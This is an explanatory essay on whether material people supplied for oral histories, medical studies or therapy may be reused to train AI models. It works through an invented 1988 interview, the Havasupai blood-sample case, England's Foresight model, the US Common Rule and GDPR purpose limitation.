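# Reusing consented material to train AI models, and what is owed to the people in it

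## What people agree to, and how their material reaches a model

Developers build AI language models, which are computer programs that produce text, by training them on very large collections of existing writing. Some of that writing comes from people who supplied it for another reason, for example when they gave an interview to a historian, joined a medical study, talked to a therapist or left family letters to an archive. Research ethicists call this secondary use, meaning use for a purpose other than the one for which the material was first created or collected. Historians and medical researchers practised secondary use long before computers, and much of their work depends on it. Training a model is a newer kind, and specialists in research ethics, privacy, oral history and archives disagree about what developers owe to the people in the material.

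An invented example illustrates the disagreement. In 1988 a woman in a small town gives a life-story interview to a local history project. She talks about her illness, her late husband and a neighbour, whom nobody consults. The tape goes to the public library, where staff transcribe it years later and put the transcript online. A company copies the page along with millions of others and trains a model on them. Oral historians call the person interviewed the narrator. The woman, her husband and the neighbour are all depicted people, a term that covers everyone a record is about, whether they took part or someone else described them.

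### From the interview to the training set

The interviewer and the narrator decide together to make the recording. What the narrator is told beforehand depends a good deal on the interviewer's habits, though the profession had standards. According to the Oral History Association's *Fall 1979 Newsletter* (1979), members of the association, the field's professional body in the United States, had adopted guidelines under which everyone in a project should know their rights, interests and responsibilities. Evaluators were to ask how a project would "protect the tapes and transcripts from unethical use". A year after the invented interview, the American Historical Association advised interviewers to explain, before recording, how they would handle editing, confidentiality and the distribution of the record. So a careful interviewer in 1988 tells the woman that the project is collecting memories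 of the town, and that the tape will go to the library, where researchers and school classes may listen to it. The misuse either of them could have foreseen was a quotation out of context, or gossip reaching the neighbour.

Afterwards she signs a release form, which is separate from informed consent. According to the National Park Service's *Oral history resources considering legal and ethical issues*, consent concerns what the narrator understands about the project and the possible uses of her interview, while the release assigns copyright to the institution that will keep it. She decides whether to sign, but the project chose the wording, which varied from form to form. In 1979 the association gave up the idea of a general guide to legal agreements because donor forms across the country had so little in common. McCartney (2025), in *Creative Solutions Found to Allow Online Access to the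 University of Alaska*, traced one archive's forms decade by decade. The earliest, from the early 1980s, stated that "the recordings can be used for scholarly and education purposes". Suppose the narrator of 1988 signs a form with that wording. She is then better documented than many narrators in the Alaska archive, which holds over 16,000 recordings, thousands of them with no agreement at all.

The project then deposits the tape with the library, which becomes its custodian, holding the material and controlling access to it. The deed of gift, the agreement that transfers material to an archive and sets any conditions, often transfers the copyright too. Alaska's form of the 1990s did so, and included a notice to narrators that the library made recordings available to researchers, writers, scholars and the interested public. Before the web, members of the public had to find out that the tape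 existed and usually had to go and ask for it.

The library decides whether to digitise a recording. Alaska's forms did not mention the internet until the early 2000s, and later principles of the Oral History Association added that narrators should be told about "the potential for electronic distribution". For older recordings, staff had to decide what to do without the narrator. McCartney reports that many archives put the material online and ask forgiveness if someone complains. The Alaska staff are more cautious. They make three documented attempts to find the narrator or next of kin, and only then consider posting the recording. In the invented case, suppose the library writes to the woman's old address, hears nothing and posts the transcript.

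Everyone who has made a decision so far has at least known the woman's name, but the engineers who choose which sites to copy do not. A developer, or a firm that compiles data for developers, runs software that goes through web pages and extracts and stores their contents. Research Live's *Generating discussion*, a guide to the data protection questions, notes that such pages may hold information that the person concerned never put there, as is the case for everyone in this interview. The library has a say if it blocks the software or if the developer asks for a licence, but nobody tells the woman that her interview is being copied.

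Engineers also decide what to filter out. Typical rules remove duplicate pages, menus and spam, and sometimes telephone numbers. A long, fluent transcript of someone talking about her life passes such filters easily. Her release form is on paper in a filing cabinet, so its wording about scholarly and educational purposes is not attached to the text. In clinical research, by contrast, dedicated teams read consent forms one by one to establish what further use each allows. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* describes this practice and studies how to speed it up.

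 Web crawling has no equivalent step.

There is a real example of this chain. For *YIELD*, De Lima and Yang (2026) assembled 2,281 transcripts to train models that conduct interviews. Of these, 1,383 are oral histories: 1,012 from NASA's Johnson Space Center, 270 from the John F. Kennedy Library and 101 from the US National Archives. They describe the collection as ethically sourced. The selection criteria they list are coverage of different settings and legal usability, which meant that a work was in the public domain or had a Creative Commons licence, a standard permission for anyone to reuse it. They corrected the transcripts by hand over several weeks, kept the speakers' names in the published data and used the collection to adjust existing language models. Many of these narrators spoke for an official record, which makes the case easier than the invented one. But one example they print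 comes from a former Peace Corps volunteer who joined at eighteen, whose situation is much closer to that of the woman of 1988.

### What training does to the interview

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes a model as a mathematical function with a general structure and a large collection of adjustable numbers. In the Office's example, 2x + 5, the structure is ax + b, and replacing 2 and 5 with 4 and 7 gives a different output for the same input. A modern model has billions of these numbers, called weights. They start as random values, so the first outputs are meaningless. Developers repeatedly run examples through the model, measure how well it does, and change the weights slightly to improve the result.

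The usual test for a language model is predicting the next token. Software splits the transcript into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the narrator said "my husband worked at the mill" and the model gave "mill" a probability of 1 per cent after the first five words, the penalty would be the negative natural logarithm of 0.01, about 4.6. At 2 per cent it would be about 3.9. The software adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats the process across the whole collection.

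Training leaves the model with a changed set of numbers, its weights. They contain no file of the transcript and no label linking a particular number to a particular interview. Her two-hour interview changed the weights very slightly, and millions of other texts changed them too. Models do sometimes retain a passage closely enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation, and a developer has no simple way to remove one interview from the weights.

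Training can also use a person's words without teaching the model to imitate that person. De Lima and Yang trained a model to predict only the interviewer's questions. The narrators' answers served as context, and one version of the training gave more weight to questions that drew more informative answers. It is not obvious whether this uses the narrators' life stories or only the interviewer's craft.

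A historian who consults the transcript has the whole text, with a name and a date on it. The Oral History Association's *OHA Statement on Ethics* (2025) says that such a reader owes it to the narrator to be faithful to her meaning, avoid quoting her out of context, and base conclusions on properly cited evidence. If the historian misinterprets her, someone else can follow the citation back to the tape. Historians also absorb general impressions from many interviews without citing any of them, but text from a trained model ordinarily includes nothing that would let a reader trace it back to her. At this last step, output, a stranger decides what to ask and the developer decides what limits to set on the answer, and neither has to know that she exists.

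A retrieval system is closer to the historian's case. It keeps documents in a store, looks up relevant ones when a user asks a question, and passes them to a model, which drafts an answer. The model's weights do not change. The system can cite the interview, and if the library removes the transcript from the store, later answers cannot draw on it.

Some custodians already restrict AI training rather than all use of AI. The Qualitative Data Repository's policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Large Language Models (LLMs)*, bars researchers who download its archived data from putting any of it into online tools that might train on what users submit, because the repository regards this as sharing the data with a third party. Researchers may use its less restricted data with services that promise by contract not to retain it. They may also run a model on their own machine with any data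 they are entitled to hold, provided they meet the usual security rules.

### What researchers, clinicians and interviewers promise

The woman spoke freely because she trusted a particular person. Material from studies and clinics reaches models by similar routes, but the people in it trusted different promises.

A researcher owes a participant an honest account of the study and its risks, along with the freedom to leave it. Specific consent is permission for a stated use that has been explained to the person. Broad consent covers a range of future uses that are not yet known, usually on condition that a committee reviews them later. Under a waiver of consent, a review board, the committee that vets research on people, allows the work to go ahead without asking them. *Registered nurse effect on long length of stay in the heart failure* reports an ordinary case, in which a board in Arkansas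 waived consent for a study of de-identified hospital records, meaning records without names or other direct identifiers. To ask the 2,274 patients and 11,448 members of their care teams, the researchers would have needed the identities that the records left out. The study did not use AI, but a hospital that wants to train a model on old records can give the same reason.

Patients talk to clinicians to get help, and clinicians owe them confidentiality under professional ethics and law. Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous (2026), in *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data*, point out that therapists occasionally record sessions to train other therapists, but only with explicit consent on a separate form, which the patient can withdraw at any time. Digital therapy companies can record every session to train AI models, and often do, mostly on the basis of a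 click on "I agree". Larrauri and colleagues regard the click as assent to a contract, well short of informed consent. Someone whose employer supplies the service must accept the terms or go without the care.

Unlike a patient, an oral history narrator talks in order to be heard, usually under her own name. The interviewer owes her respect for her dignity, privacy and safety, and wherever possible a chance to correct, cut or close the interview before anyone else hears it. Under the association's statement, interviewers should also avoid promises they cannot keep and explain that people may use an accessible interview "in any number of ways". The narrator has strong control over the interview before its release but little afterwards. Removing names from a training set protects a patient but deprives a narrator of credit for her own story. De Lima and Yang followed normal oral history practice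 when they kept the speakers' names, though doing the same with therapy transcripts would have been a serious breach.

### What the forms cover

A local history project in 1988 could not have written a clause about training language models, so the lack of one is no evidence of what the woman would have wanted. Newer forms could include one but seldom do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb give an informed estimate, rather than a count, that most consent forms in clinical research allow secondary research in general terms and that few, if any, mention training AI. In *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 114 trials that involved AI and had public consent documents. In 66 trials, the documents did not disclose what type of AI the trial used or what it was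 for. In 51, they gave no information about what would happen to a participant's data after withdrawal, and in four they offered a choice. These figures concern AI used in the trials themselves, but forms that leave that out are unlikely to describe a model that someone may train years later.

Practice varies even within the University of Kentucky. The *Deed of Gift* (2025) used by its Louie B. Nunn Center for Oral History accepts interviews "for scholarly, research and educational uses" and permits publication in all media "whether now known or hereafter devised". It does not mention AI. But the center's director, Douglas Boyd, designed a new system, SpeakEZ, to be closed so that no interview would feed machine learning, according to the Oral History Association's *Author Interview* (2026). The university's sample consent wording for research studies, by contrast, tells participants that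 their data will train AI models and that removing it afterwards may not be possible. Elsewhere, a library's agreement, JML (2026), has a box narrators can tick to let the library transcribe their recording with AI, which is a much narrower permission. McCartney's colleagues in Alaska have begun to consider an AI clause but have no clear idea yet what it would look like.

The Oral History Association's *For Participants in Oral History Interviews* (2025) warns narrators that the uses an interviewer describes are not guaranteed, and that technologies change. When technologies change, custodians should respect the narrator's initial intent as much as possible. For the woman interviewed in 1988, the evidence of that intent is one line about scholarly and educational purposes and whatever the interviewer told her that afternoon. She may have meant only that people could come and listen to the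 interview. But the line might also cover a university training a model to study regional speech, and a company selling a chatbot to students could argue that it covers its use too.

Medical consent wording is similarly open to interpretation. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) quotes a consent clause that reads "agree for future research on health and disease", and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes it as particularly difficult to decide whether consent to one research project allows the data to be used to train a general model with uses nobody foresaw. The main views divide over what the original consent permitted. The answer can depend on whether one goes by the wording of the form, what the person understood when signing it, or what she would have accepted if asked.

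## The view that a new purpose needs new consent

A schoolteacher who has permission to play the 1988 tape to a class may not sell a copy to a radio station. If the woman on the tape complained, her signed consent form would not justify the sale, because she signed it for something else. People who hold that a new purpose needs new consent apply the same reasoning to training a model. They argue that the narrator, the patient and the blood donor agreed to other uses, so anyone who wants to train a model on their material has to go back and ask them.

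### What consent permits

This view rests on an account of consent as a waiver, which Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill developed in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). People have standing claims against one another. For example, a surgeon may not cut a stranger open, and a doctor may not repeat what a patient said in the consulting room. Consent waives one such claim, for a particular person doing a particular thing, and leaves the rest in force. A patient who agrees to have her appendix removed has not agreed to the removal of her gall bladder, even if the surgeon is already operating and thinks it would help her.

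Applied to AI training, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who supply samples, records or confidences have a claim that others will not use them without permission.
2. Consent lifts that claim only for acts within its scope.
3. The scope depends on what the person asking and the person agreeing made clear to each other.
4. Nobody made clear to these people that their material might train a model, and the purpose they did hear about was a different one.
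5. Training is therefore outside the scope, the original claim still stands, and the developer needs new consent.

None of the premises requires that training be harmful. The second premise is also stronger than it looks, because people consent to an act under a particular description. A woman may agree to an operation without knowing that it will leave her infertile. She has not agreed to be sterilised, even though the operation and the sterilisation are the same event. For the same reason, a developer who has consent for "research" cannot establish consent for "training a model" merely by showing that training is a kind of research.

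Philosophers disagree about what determines the scope of consent. If it depended on the private intention of the person consenting, an honest interviewer could break the terms without any way of knowing them. Relying on the literal wording would let a careful drafter write "research" and then do almost anything with the material. Tom Dougherty argues in *The Scope of Consent* (2021) that the scope depends on the evidence about how to interpret what the person did in giving consent. For the narrator of 1988, that evidence includes what the interviewer told her as well as the release form, and neither seems to cover a commercial chatbot.

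The first premise is the weak one when the material is already public. Consent waives a claim, so it is needed only where a claim exists. Nobody asks permission to read a page on a library's website, and a developer can say that a woman who released her interview to the public has no claim left to waive. Her defenders can answer that letting people listen is different from letting a company build a product. They then have to show why she has a claim against the product, which a theory of consent will not explain. The argument is stronger for medical records, tissue samples and restricted collections, where a duty of confidence exists before anybody signs anything.

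The waiver account also does not require ever longer consent forms. Any act can be truthfully described in endless ways, and Manson and O'Neill thought it a mistake to demand consent to every description. A person can knowingly agree to something broad. The new-consent view requires only that broad agreements have limits and that training a general model falls outside most such agreements.

### The Havasupai blood samples

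The best-known test of the argument involved blood samples from the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people whose village lies at the bottom of the Grand Canyon in Arizona. Many of them had diabetes, and members asked John Martin, an anthropologist they knew at Arizona State University, for help. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, and researchers took blood from members of the tribe between 1990 and 1994. According to Amy Harmon, who reported the case for the *New York Times* in 2010, the donors understood the project to be about diabetes. The form they signed stated a broader aim, to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders".

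The diabetes research produced little. Researchers kept the samples and used them to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia into the Americas. Markow defended this work, as Harmon reported, by saying "I was doing good science." The tribe learned of it in 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, a member, attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university and asked whether the student had permission to use Havasupai blood. An inquiry found about two dozen articles based on the samples. The tribe banned the university's researchers from its land and, along with some of the donors, went to court. A trial judge dismissed the claims, but an appeals court revived them in 2008. In April 2010 the university's governing board settled, agreeing to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe, return the blood and provide other help. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on what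 the original consent covered.

The form's wording arguably covered the schizophrenia research, since schizophrenia is a behavioural or medical disorder. Whether it covered the research on inbreeding is more doubtful, and the research on migration is harder still to include. Judged by what the donors understood, the consent covered none of this research. On Dougherty's account, the conversations in the village count as evidence alongside the form, which weakens the university's case because its own people took part in them.

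The later studies did nobody any physical harm, since the blood had already been drawn for a purpose the donors supported, but they did cause other kinds of harm. Members of the tribe found the work on inbreeding insulting, and the migration research contradicted their account of their origin in the canyon, which they regard as a basis of their right to the land. On the new-consent view, these harms cannot be all that was wrong, because much of the distress came from finding out about the studies. If Tilousi had stayed at home that day, the articles would have kept appearing in journals that nobody in the village read, and on this view the donors would still have been wronged.

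The philosopher Arthur Ripstein has an example that fits. A stranger lets himself into someone's house while the owner is away, naps in the bed on clean linen he has brought with him, and leaves no trace. The owner loses nothing and never knows. Most people still think that the stranger has wronged the owner, since it was for the owner to say who came in. On the waiver account, unauthorised research on stored blood is the same sort of wrong. Someone who believes that only harm matters can reply that naps of this kind are objectionable because they so often go badly, and the example will not move that person. It does help to explain the settlement, though. Blood has a spiritual meaning for the Havasupai, and they wanted theirs back as well as compensation for distress. (Whether the tribe as a body had authority over the research is a further question.)

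### Foresight and the records of 57 million people

In 2025 a similar dispute arose in England, this time over an AI model called Foresight. It learns to predict the next event in a patient's medical history, such as an admission, diagnosis or prescription, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. According to DESIblitz, its developers built the current version on Llama 2, a language model from Meta. *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, published by King's College London in May 2025, announced a pilot in which researchers there and at University College London were training Foresight on the de-identified records of 57 million people, roughly everyone in England. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data runs from November 2018 to December 2023 and contains over 10 billion events of more than 40,000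 types.

Some of this came from general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who hold the fullest record of most patients' lives. In 2020, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, had collected coded GP records under emergency directions for work on Covid-19. *UK AI 2025* (2025), a set of slides by a member of the Foresight team, states in a footnote that the data was available only for Covid-related research.

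The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected within weeks. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reported in June that both said they had not known anyone was using the pandemic data to train an AI model. Through a joint committee, they asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said that patients must be able to trust that nobody is using their data "beyond what they've given permission for" (RCGP, 2025). NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review. GPs could object because each practice is legally responsible for the records it holds. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) describes a proposal to move control of those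 records from clinicians to politicians.

Hawthorne's phrase is not quite accurate. Patients had not given permission for the Covid research either, since NHS England collected the data by legal direction and patients could at most opt out. Strictly, then, nobody exceeded the patients' consent, because there was none. The government did give permission, but only for an emergency. The argument about waivers still applies, because the pandemic was the excuse for not asking patients, and that excuse covers only what the emergency required.

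NHS England can answer that the work stayed within the Covid purpose. Its case study gives the aim as predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic", and describes uses beyond Covid research as something the team hopes for later. This is a generous reading, because the examples in the King's announcement are hospitalisation, heart attacks and new diagnoses. If predicting those counts as Covid research because the patients lived through the pandemic, it is hard to think of medical research on recent records that would not count.

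The rest of the defence concerns safeguards and benefits. Only approved researchers could use the records, inside a closed computing system that neither the data nor the trained model could leave. The companies that supplied the computing power could see neither. Members of the public had helped to review the project. The team also argued that a model meant for everyone has to be trained on data from everyone, including people in the small groups and with the rare diseases that research usually misses. The safeguards are a serious answer to the worry that patients' private information will get out, but they do not address whether anyone had authorised this use.

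medConfidential, a group that campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, took the matter to the Information Commissioner in July 2025. In its complaint, medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), it alleged that Foresight had gone ahead under an umbrella agreement from 2020 on heart disease and Covid. A board at Health Data Research UK, a charity, approved projects under that agreement, and medConfidential could find no sign that NHS England's own advisory group or the GPs' representatives had reviewed this one. Citing published minutes, it added that NHS England had since closed that route to approval, and that when its advisory group looked at the other projects waiting in the queue, it did not support most of them. medConfidential is an opponent of the project, but that last point does suggest that the two sets of reviewers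 were applying different standards. The group also disputes the view, which it attributes to NHS England, that stripping names out meant no personal data was involved.

In mid-July 2025, NHS England's page still described the project as paused. In August 2026 the team released a preprint, a paper posted ahead of journal publication. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the preprint contains no results from the secure system, because before the pause the team had not asked for any to be checked and released. medConfidential adds that nobody has submitted the project for approval, and that the investigation's report does not seem to be public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether NHS England decided that the training was within the Covid purpose, or what restarting the project would require.

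Meanwhile the government opened the same GP data to other research by a different route. *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (Gray, 2026) explains the legal directions that took effect in February. NHS England must now share the pandemic GP records for health research unconnected with Covid, but only with approved studies, and only for participants who have explicitly agreed to let that study have their data. Separate rules cover people who lack the capacity to decide. UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England, which all run large volunteer studies, were the first to apply. NHS England audited how each had obtained consent, and a panel that included the National Data Guardian and representatives of both doctors' bodies reviewed the results.

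This is close to the new-consent view in practice. Officials already held the data and could have argued that health research was near enough to the original purpose, but they did not treat the first collection as settling the matter. Even so, participants agreed to health research in general, and Gray's paper does not mention AI. Whether a volunteer who signed up for health research has agreed to the training of a model is the same question the Havasupai case raised, though the consent form here was better.

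### The price of asking

Arizona State's researchers could easily have asked the donors for new consent, because they knew who the donors were and the donors lived in one village. AI developers can seldom ask so easily. Writing to 57 million patients would be expensive, and developers can't ask patients who have died. Researchers who work from de-identified records, as in the Arkansas heart failure study, don't know whom to contact.

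Defenders reply that the difficulty of getting consent does not remove the need for it. Being unable to reach a house's owner does not entitle someone to sleep there. A developer can leave out the people it cannot find, and a company training a general language model on billions of pages would lose little by omitting one library's interviews. The reply is much harder for a historian to accept when everyone in the town being studied has died. It would also forbid too much, since the neighbour in the 1988 interview never agreed to anything, and a rule against using what others say about a person without that person's consent would rule out most life stories. So defenders have to allow that people's claims weaken with time, or that a good enough reason can outweigh them, as many people thought the pandemic did.

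Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian went further, arguing in 2016 that medical research is nearly always a good enough reason to use health records without consent. They said people have a duty of easy rescue, like that of a passer-by who can save a drowning child and suffer only muddy trousers. They considered contributing a health record almost no burden, and put the yearly chance that an American patient's electronic record will be breached at 0.02 per cent. They concluded that ethics committees should routinely allow low-risk uses without consent.

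Ploug (2020) answers them at length in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*. Ploug argues that rescue means preventing harm, and that research often prevents none, because it may confirm what doctors knew, find nothing, or lead to a drug that few can afford. Someone who wanted to prevent the most harm might do better to give blood or money. Ploug accepts a general duty to help others, but says it leaves people free to choose how. The state may tax them to pay for research because money is impersonal, whereas a health record describes its owner and serves particular ends, which the owner may not share. This argument is persuasive about individual duty but less so about the state, since many countries compel people to answer a census, which is also personal, and few people consider that outrageous.

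Ploug also denies that using patients' records does them almost no harm, since research can hurt them even if nobody identifies them. One study found that people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 cost the health service about €1,400 a year more than average. That finding can feed prejudice against fat people however well the researchers guard the data. The Havasupai case raises the same concern. Individual consent may not be the remedy, because a woman who refuses to take part will face the same prejudice once the study is published using everyone else's records. Ploug replies that people who see such a study coming can protest and urge others to refuse as well, but this works better for a tribe of 650 than for the patients of a national health service.

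### When the people who refuse are different

Asking for consent can also bias a study's results, because the people who refuse may differ from those who agree. This is called consent bias or selection bias. Suppose 60 per cent of patients agree to a study, and a condition affects 10 per cent of them but 20 per cent of those who refuse. The true rate is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20, or 14 per cent, but the researchers would find 10 per cent. Porsdam Mann and colleagues regard errors of this kind as a cause of avoidable deaths.

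The differences can be large. Fry and colleagues reported in 2017 that only about 5.5 per cent of the people UK Biobank invited had joined, and that those who did were less likely to smoke, to be obese or to live in poor areas than others of their age. But an unrepresentative sample does not always give a wrong answer, as Ploug points out. Smoking may raise the risk of cancer by the same proportion among volunteers as among everyone else, even if fewer volunteers smoke. Researchers can also sometimes correct for the gap. If the refusers in the example have more of the condition only because they are older, and the researchers know the ages of the whole population, they can give older volunteers more weight and get an estimate close to 14 per cent. Adjusting for age will not help if people refuse because they have the condition and are ashamed of it.

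Ploug adds that dropping the consent requirement can distort the data. In the surveys he cites, between 12 and 15 per cent of patients said that worries about their records had led them to keep something from a doctor. Those surveys were about records in general, and do not show that more patients would withhold information if consent were no longer required. Still, training a model on every record does little to make a hospital's data more complete if patients have begun to leave things out.

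His reply was mainly about studies that measure something, and it is weaker for a model such as Foresight. Statisticians can give more weight to the few members of a small group who agreed, but only if some did. If no patients with a rare disease agree, the model will have little basis for predicting what happens to the next one. This is the best argument against requiring consent for a national medical model. It hardly applies to a company that wants therapy transcripts for a chatbot, unless the company can say which patients would be worse off without the transcripts.

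Another objection is that consent is an empty formality, since people click "I agree" without reading. They do, but this weakens the developer's position at least as much as that of the person in the record. If an unread click doesn't count as consent, a company that relies on one has no permission to train. The objection does show that sending people another twenty pages of terms would achieve little.

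Ploug's preferred remedy, which he developed with Søren Holm, is meta consent, in which people decide in advance how they want to be asked for consent. A patient might give blanket permission for some kinds of research but ask to be contacted about each project of another kind, such as AI training. Researchers would then have fewer letters to send, but this would not help the woman of 1988, because nobody can now ask her what she would prefer. Not everyone who thinks of consent as a waiver supports meta consent, and Manson has written two articles against it.

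## The view that review and safeguards can replace new consent

Researchers routinely use old medical records without contacting the patients, and in the United States and Europe the law often lets them. People who defend this practice accept that patients and narrators have interests worth protecting, but deny that asking again is the only way to protect them, or even a good way. A committee can judge whether a project is worth its risks. A hospital can remove names and keep the files on its own computers, and a contract can forbid researchers to pass anything on. A consent form only records that someone accepted the risk. Safeguards can also protect people who never had a form to sign, like the neighbour in the 1988 interview.

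### The Common Rule

US federal agencies share a set of regulations on research with people, called the Common Rule. The current version, given in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A university team that trains a model on interviews and publishes what it learns is doing research. A hospital that adjusts a model to shorten its own waiting lists may not be, nor may a company that only wants a better product.

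The rule protects "human subjects", who must be living people. With existing records, it applies if the researcher obtains, uses or studies a person's identifiable private information. Information is private if, for example, the person supplied it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that nobody will make it public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or could readily find out. So a transcript can be identifiable to the clinic that made it but not to a researcher who receives a copy without names. Federal agencies must reconsider what "identifiable" means at least every four years, with advice from experts in matching data.

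The rule does not cover oral history, journalism, biography or historical scholarship, as long as the work focuses directly on the specific individuals it collects information about. The Oral History Association's *Information about IRBs and Oral History* says this exclusion implies no judgement on whether oral history is research in a wider sense. OHRP, the federal office that interprets the rule, says the exclusion does not cover work that generalises from those individuals to other people. A biographer of the woman interviewed in 1988 therefore needs no approval under the rule. An engineer who trains a model on her interview and ten thousand others is not interested in her in particular, so the engineer cannot rely on the exclusion that covered the original interviewer.

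The engineer may not need it, because the rule also exempts much secondary research. Researchers may reuse identifiable private information without consent in any of these cases:

- The information is publicly available.
- They record it so that nobody can readily tell who the people are, and they do not contact or re-identify them.
- They are using health information for research or certain other purposes under HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of medical records.
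- They work for a federal agency and reuse information the government collected for something else, under federal privacy laws.

The rule does not require a review board to approve these projects either, so an exempt project can go ahead without review or consent. This is a problem for anyone who argues that review can replace consent.

Researchers can also rely on broad consent. The person must have received a general description of the research that might follow, with enough detail for a reasonable person to expect the consent to cover the new project. The form must warn people that they will not be told about particular studies and might have refused some of them. A board checks that the project falls within the consent. A reasonable person who agreed to "health research" would probably expect it to include a model that reads scans, but probably not a general chatbot. If someone refuses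 broad consent, a board cannot later waive consent for that person's identifiable material. This rule respects refusals, but it gives institutions a reason not to ask for broad consent.

For everyone else, a board can waive consent if it finds that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations;
- the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
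- they could not practicably do it with the identifiers removed, if they plan to keep them;
- the waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare;
- the researchers will give people further information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

If people have a right to say who uses their records, every waiver adversely affects that right, so the condition about rights would prevent boards from ever granting one. Boards therefore have to read the condition as referring to other rights, such as confidentiality, which means the rule already excludes the new-consent view.

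Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady point out in *Data Procurement and Consent* that some of the data in AI projects comes from people who agreed to future uses, and some from people in studies where a board waived consent. Patients in the second group may not understand that their data trained a model, or may have seen only a general notice about research when they registered at the hospital. Rahimzadeh and colleagues advise investigators to find better ways of telling these patients, which would be a small burden compared with seeking consent.

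### Three files under the American rules

Suppose a university team with a federal grant wants to train a model on the 1988 interview. The rule does not protect the dead, so it does not cover the woman's late husband, or the woman herself if she has died. If she is alive, the team can still use the transcript without asking her or a review board, because it is on the library's website and the rule exempts publicly available information. The exemption also covers what she said about the neighbour. It applies because the library posted the transcript after its letter went unanswered. The staff were deciding whether people could read the interview, and probably did not realise that they were also settling its status under federal research rules.

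Now suppose the team wants recorded interviews with living psychiatric patients at the university's own clinic, with the names still attached. These patients are plainly human subjects. If HIPAA governs the team's use of the recordings, the Common Rule exempts the research, but HIPAA still requires that either the patients authorise the research or a board waive their authorisation. If HIPAA does not govern that use, the team needs consent or a Common Rule waiver. The waiver's condition about identifiers would be hard to meet, because the team can model how patients describe depression without their names, and the board can tell the team to remove them.

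If the clinic removes the names and keeps any key that would restore them, the rule may no longer apply. *FAQs from Applicants* summarises older federal guidance that treats information as identifiable only if the researchers can link it to specific people, directly or through a code. Under that test, the team has no human subjects and can train its model without consent, a waiver or a review. But the patients' words have hardly changed. A woman who told her doctor about an affair would recognise every sentence, and perhaps her sister would too. If the interviews came from a study under the 2018 rules, the original consent form should have stated whether they could be reused this way, but the rule requires no such statement for ordinary treatment.

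The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, so a company that does the same work without federal support can usually ignore all these steps. It can copy the 1988 interview without asking which exemption applies, and buy the de-identified clinic interviews without promising not to re-identify anyone, unless the seller insists. HIPAA still prevents the clinic from simply handing over the named interviews, but it binds only health providers, insurers and their contractors, and many wellness apps are none of these. However, the Food and Drug Administration has its own consent rules for clinical studies of medical devices, which can include software, and Maryland applies the federal standards to research on people whoever pays for it. Where no such rule applies, a patient's protection can depend on who funds the research, which is hard to defend on any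 of the views in this debate.

### Purpose limitation in Europe

European data protection law applies to companies and universities alike. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, contains the rule of purpose limitation, under which an organisation must collect personal data for stated purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. As Funta and Kohlenz (2026) explain, this is not a rigid ban on new purposes, because the GDPR also provides a test of compatibility. The organisation has to consider:

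- how the old and new purposes are linked;
- the setting in which it collected the data, and what people could reasonably expect;
- how sensitive the data is;
- what the reuse could do to the people concerned;
- what safeguards are in place.

A therapy company that wanted to train a general chatbot on its sessions would struggle to pass this test. Treating patients has little to do with building a chatbot, the material is highly sensitive, and patients expect secrecy. ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals* also reproduces a passage stating that nobody should reuse data in breach of a binding duty of secrecy, which therapists normally have. Relying on a new legal ground might not help either. WP29, a group of European data protection regulators, took the view that this could not make an incompatible purpose lawful under the directive that preceded the GDPR.

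The GDPR treats researchers and archives much more favourably. It counts reuse for scientific or historical research, statistics and archiving in the public interest as compatible with the original purpose, provided that suitable safeguards are in place. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) confirm that researchers can skip the compatibility test. They still need a legal basis, though they can often keep the original one. For health data they also need a further ground, such as a national law that allows the research, or explicit consent, which can be broad. Another possible ground is that the person manifestly made the information public. This looks doubtful for the woman interviewed in 1988, because she told an interviewer about her illness but the library put the interview online. It does not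 cover anything she said about her neighbour's health.

Only genuinely scientific work gets this treatment. The draft lists six factors that indicate work is scientific, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026) names four of them: a methodical approach, ethical standards, verifiable results and independence. Commercial research can qualify, but a company that trains a model in secret and lets no outsider check its results would have trouble meeting at least the verifiability factor.

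The GDPR leaves out the dead, as the Common Rule does, although member states may protect them. Denmark does so for ten years.

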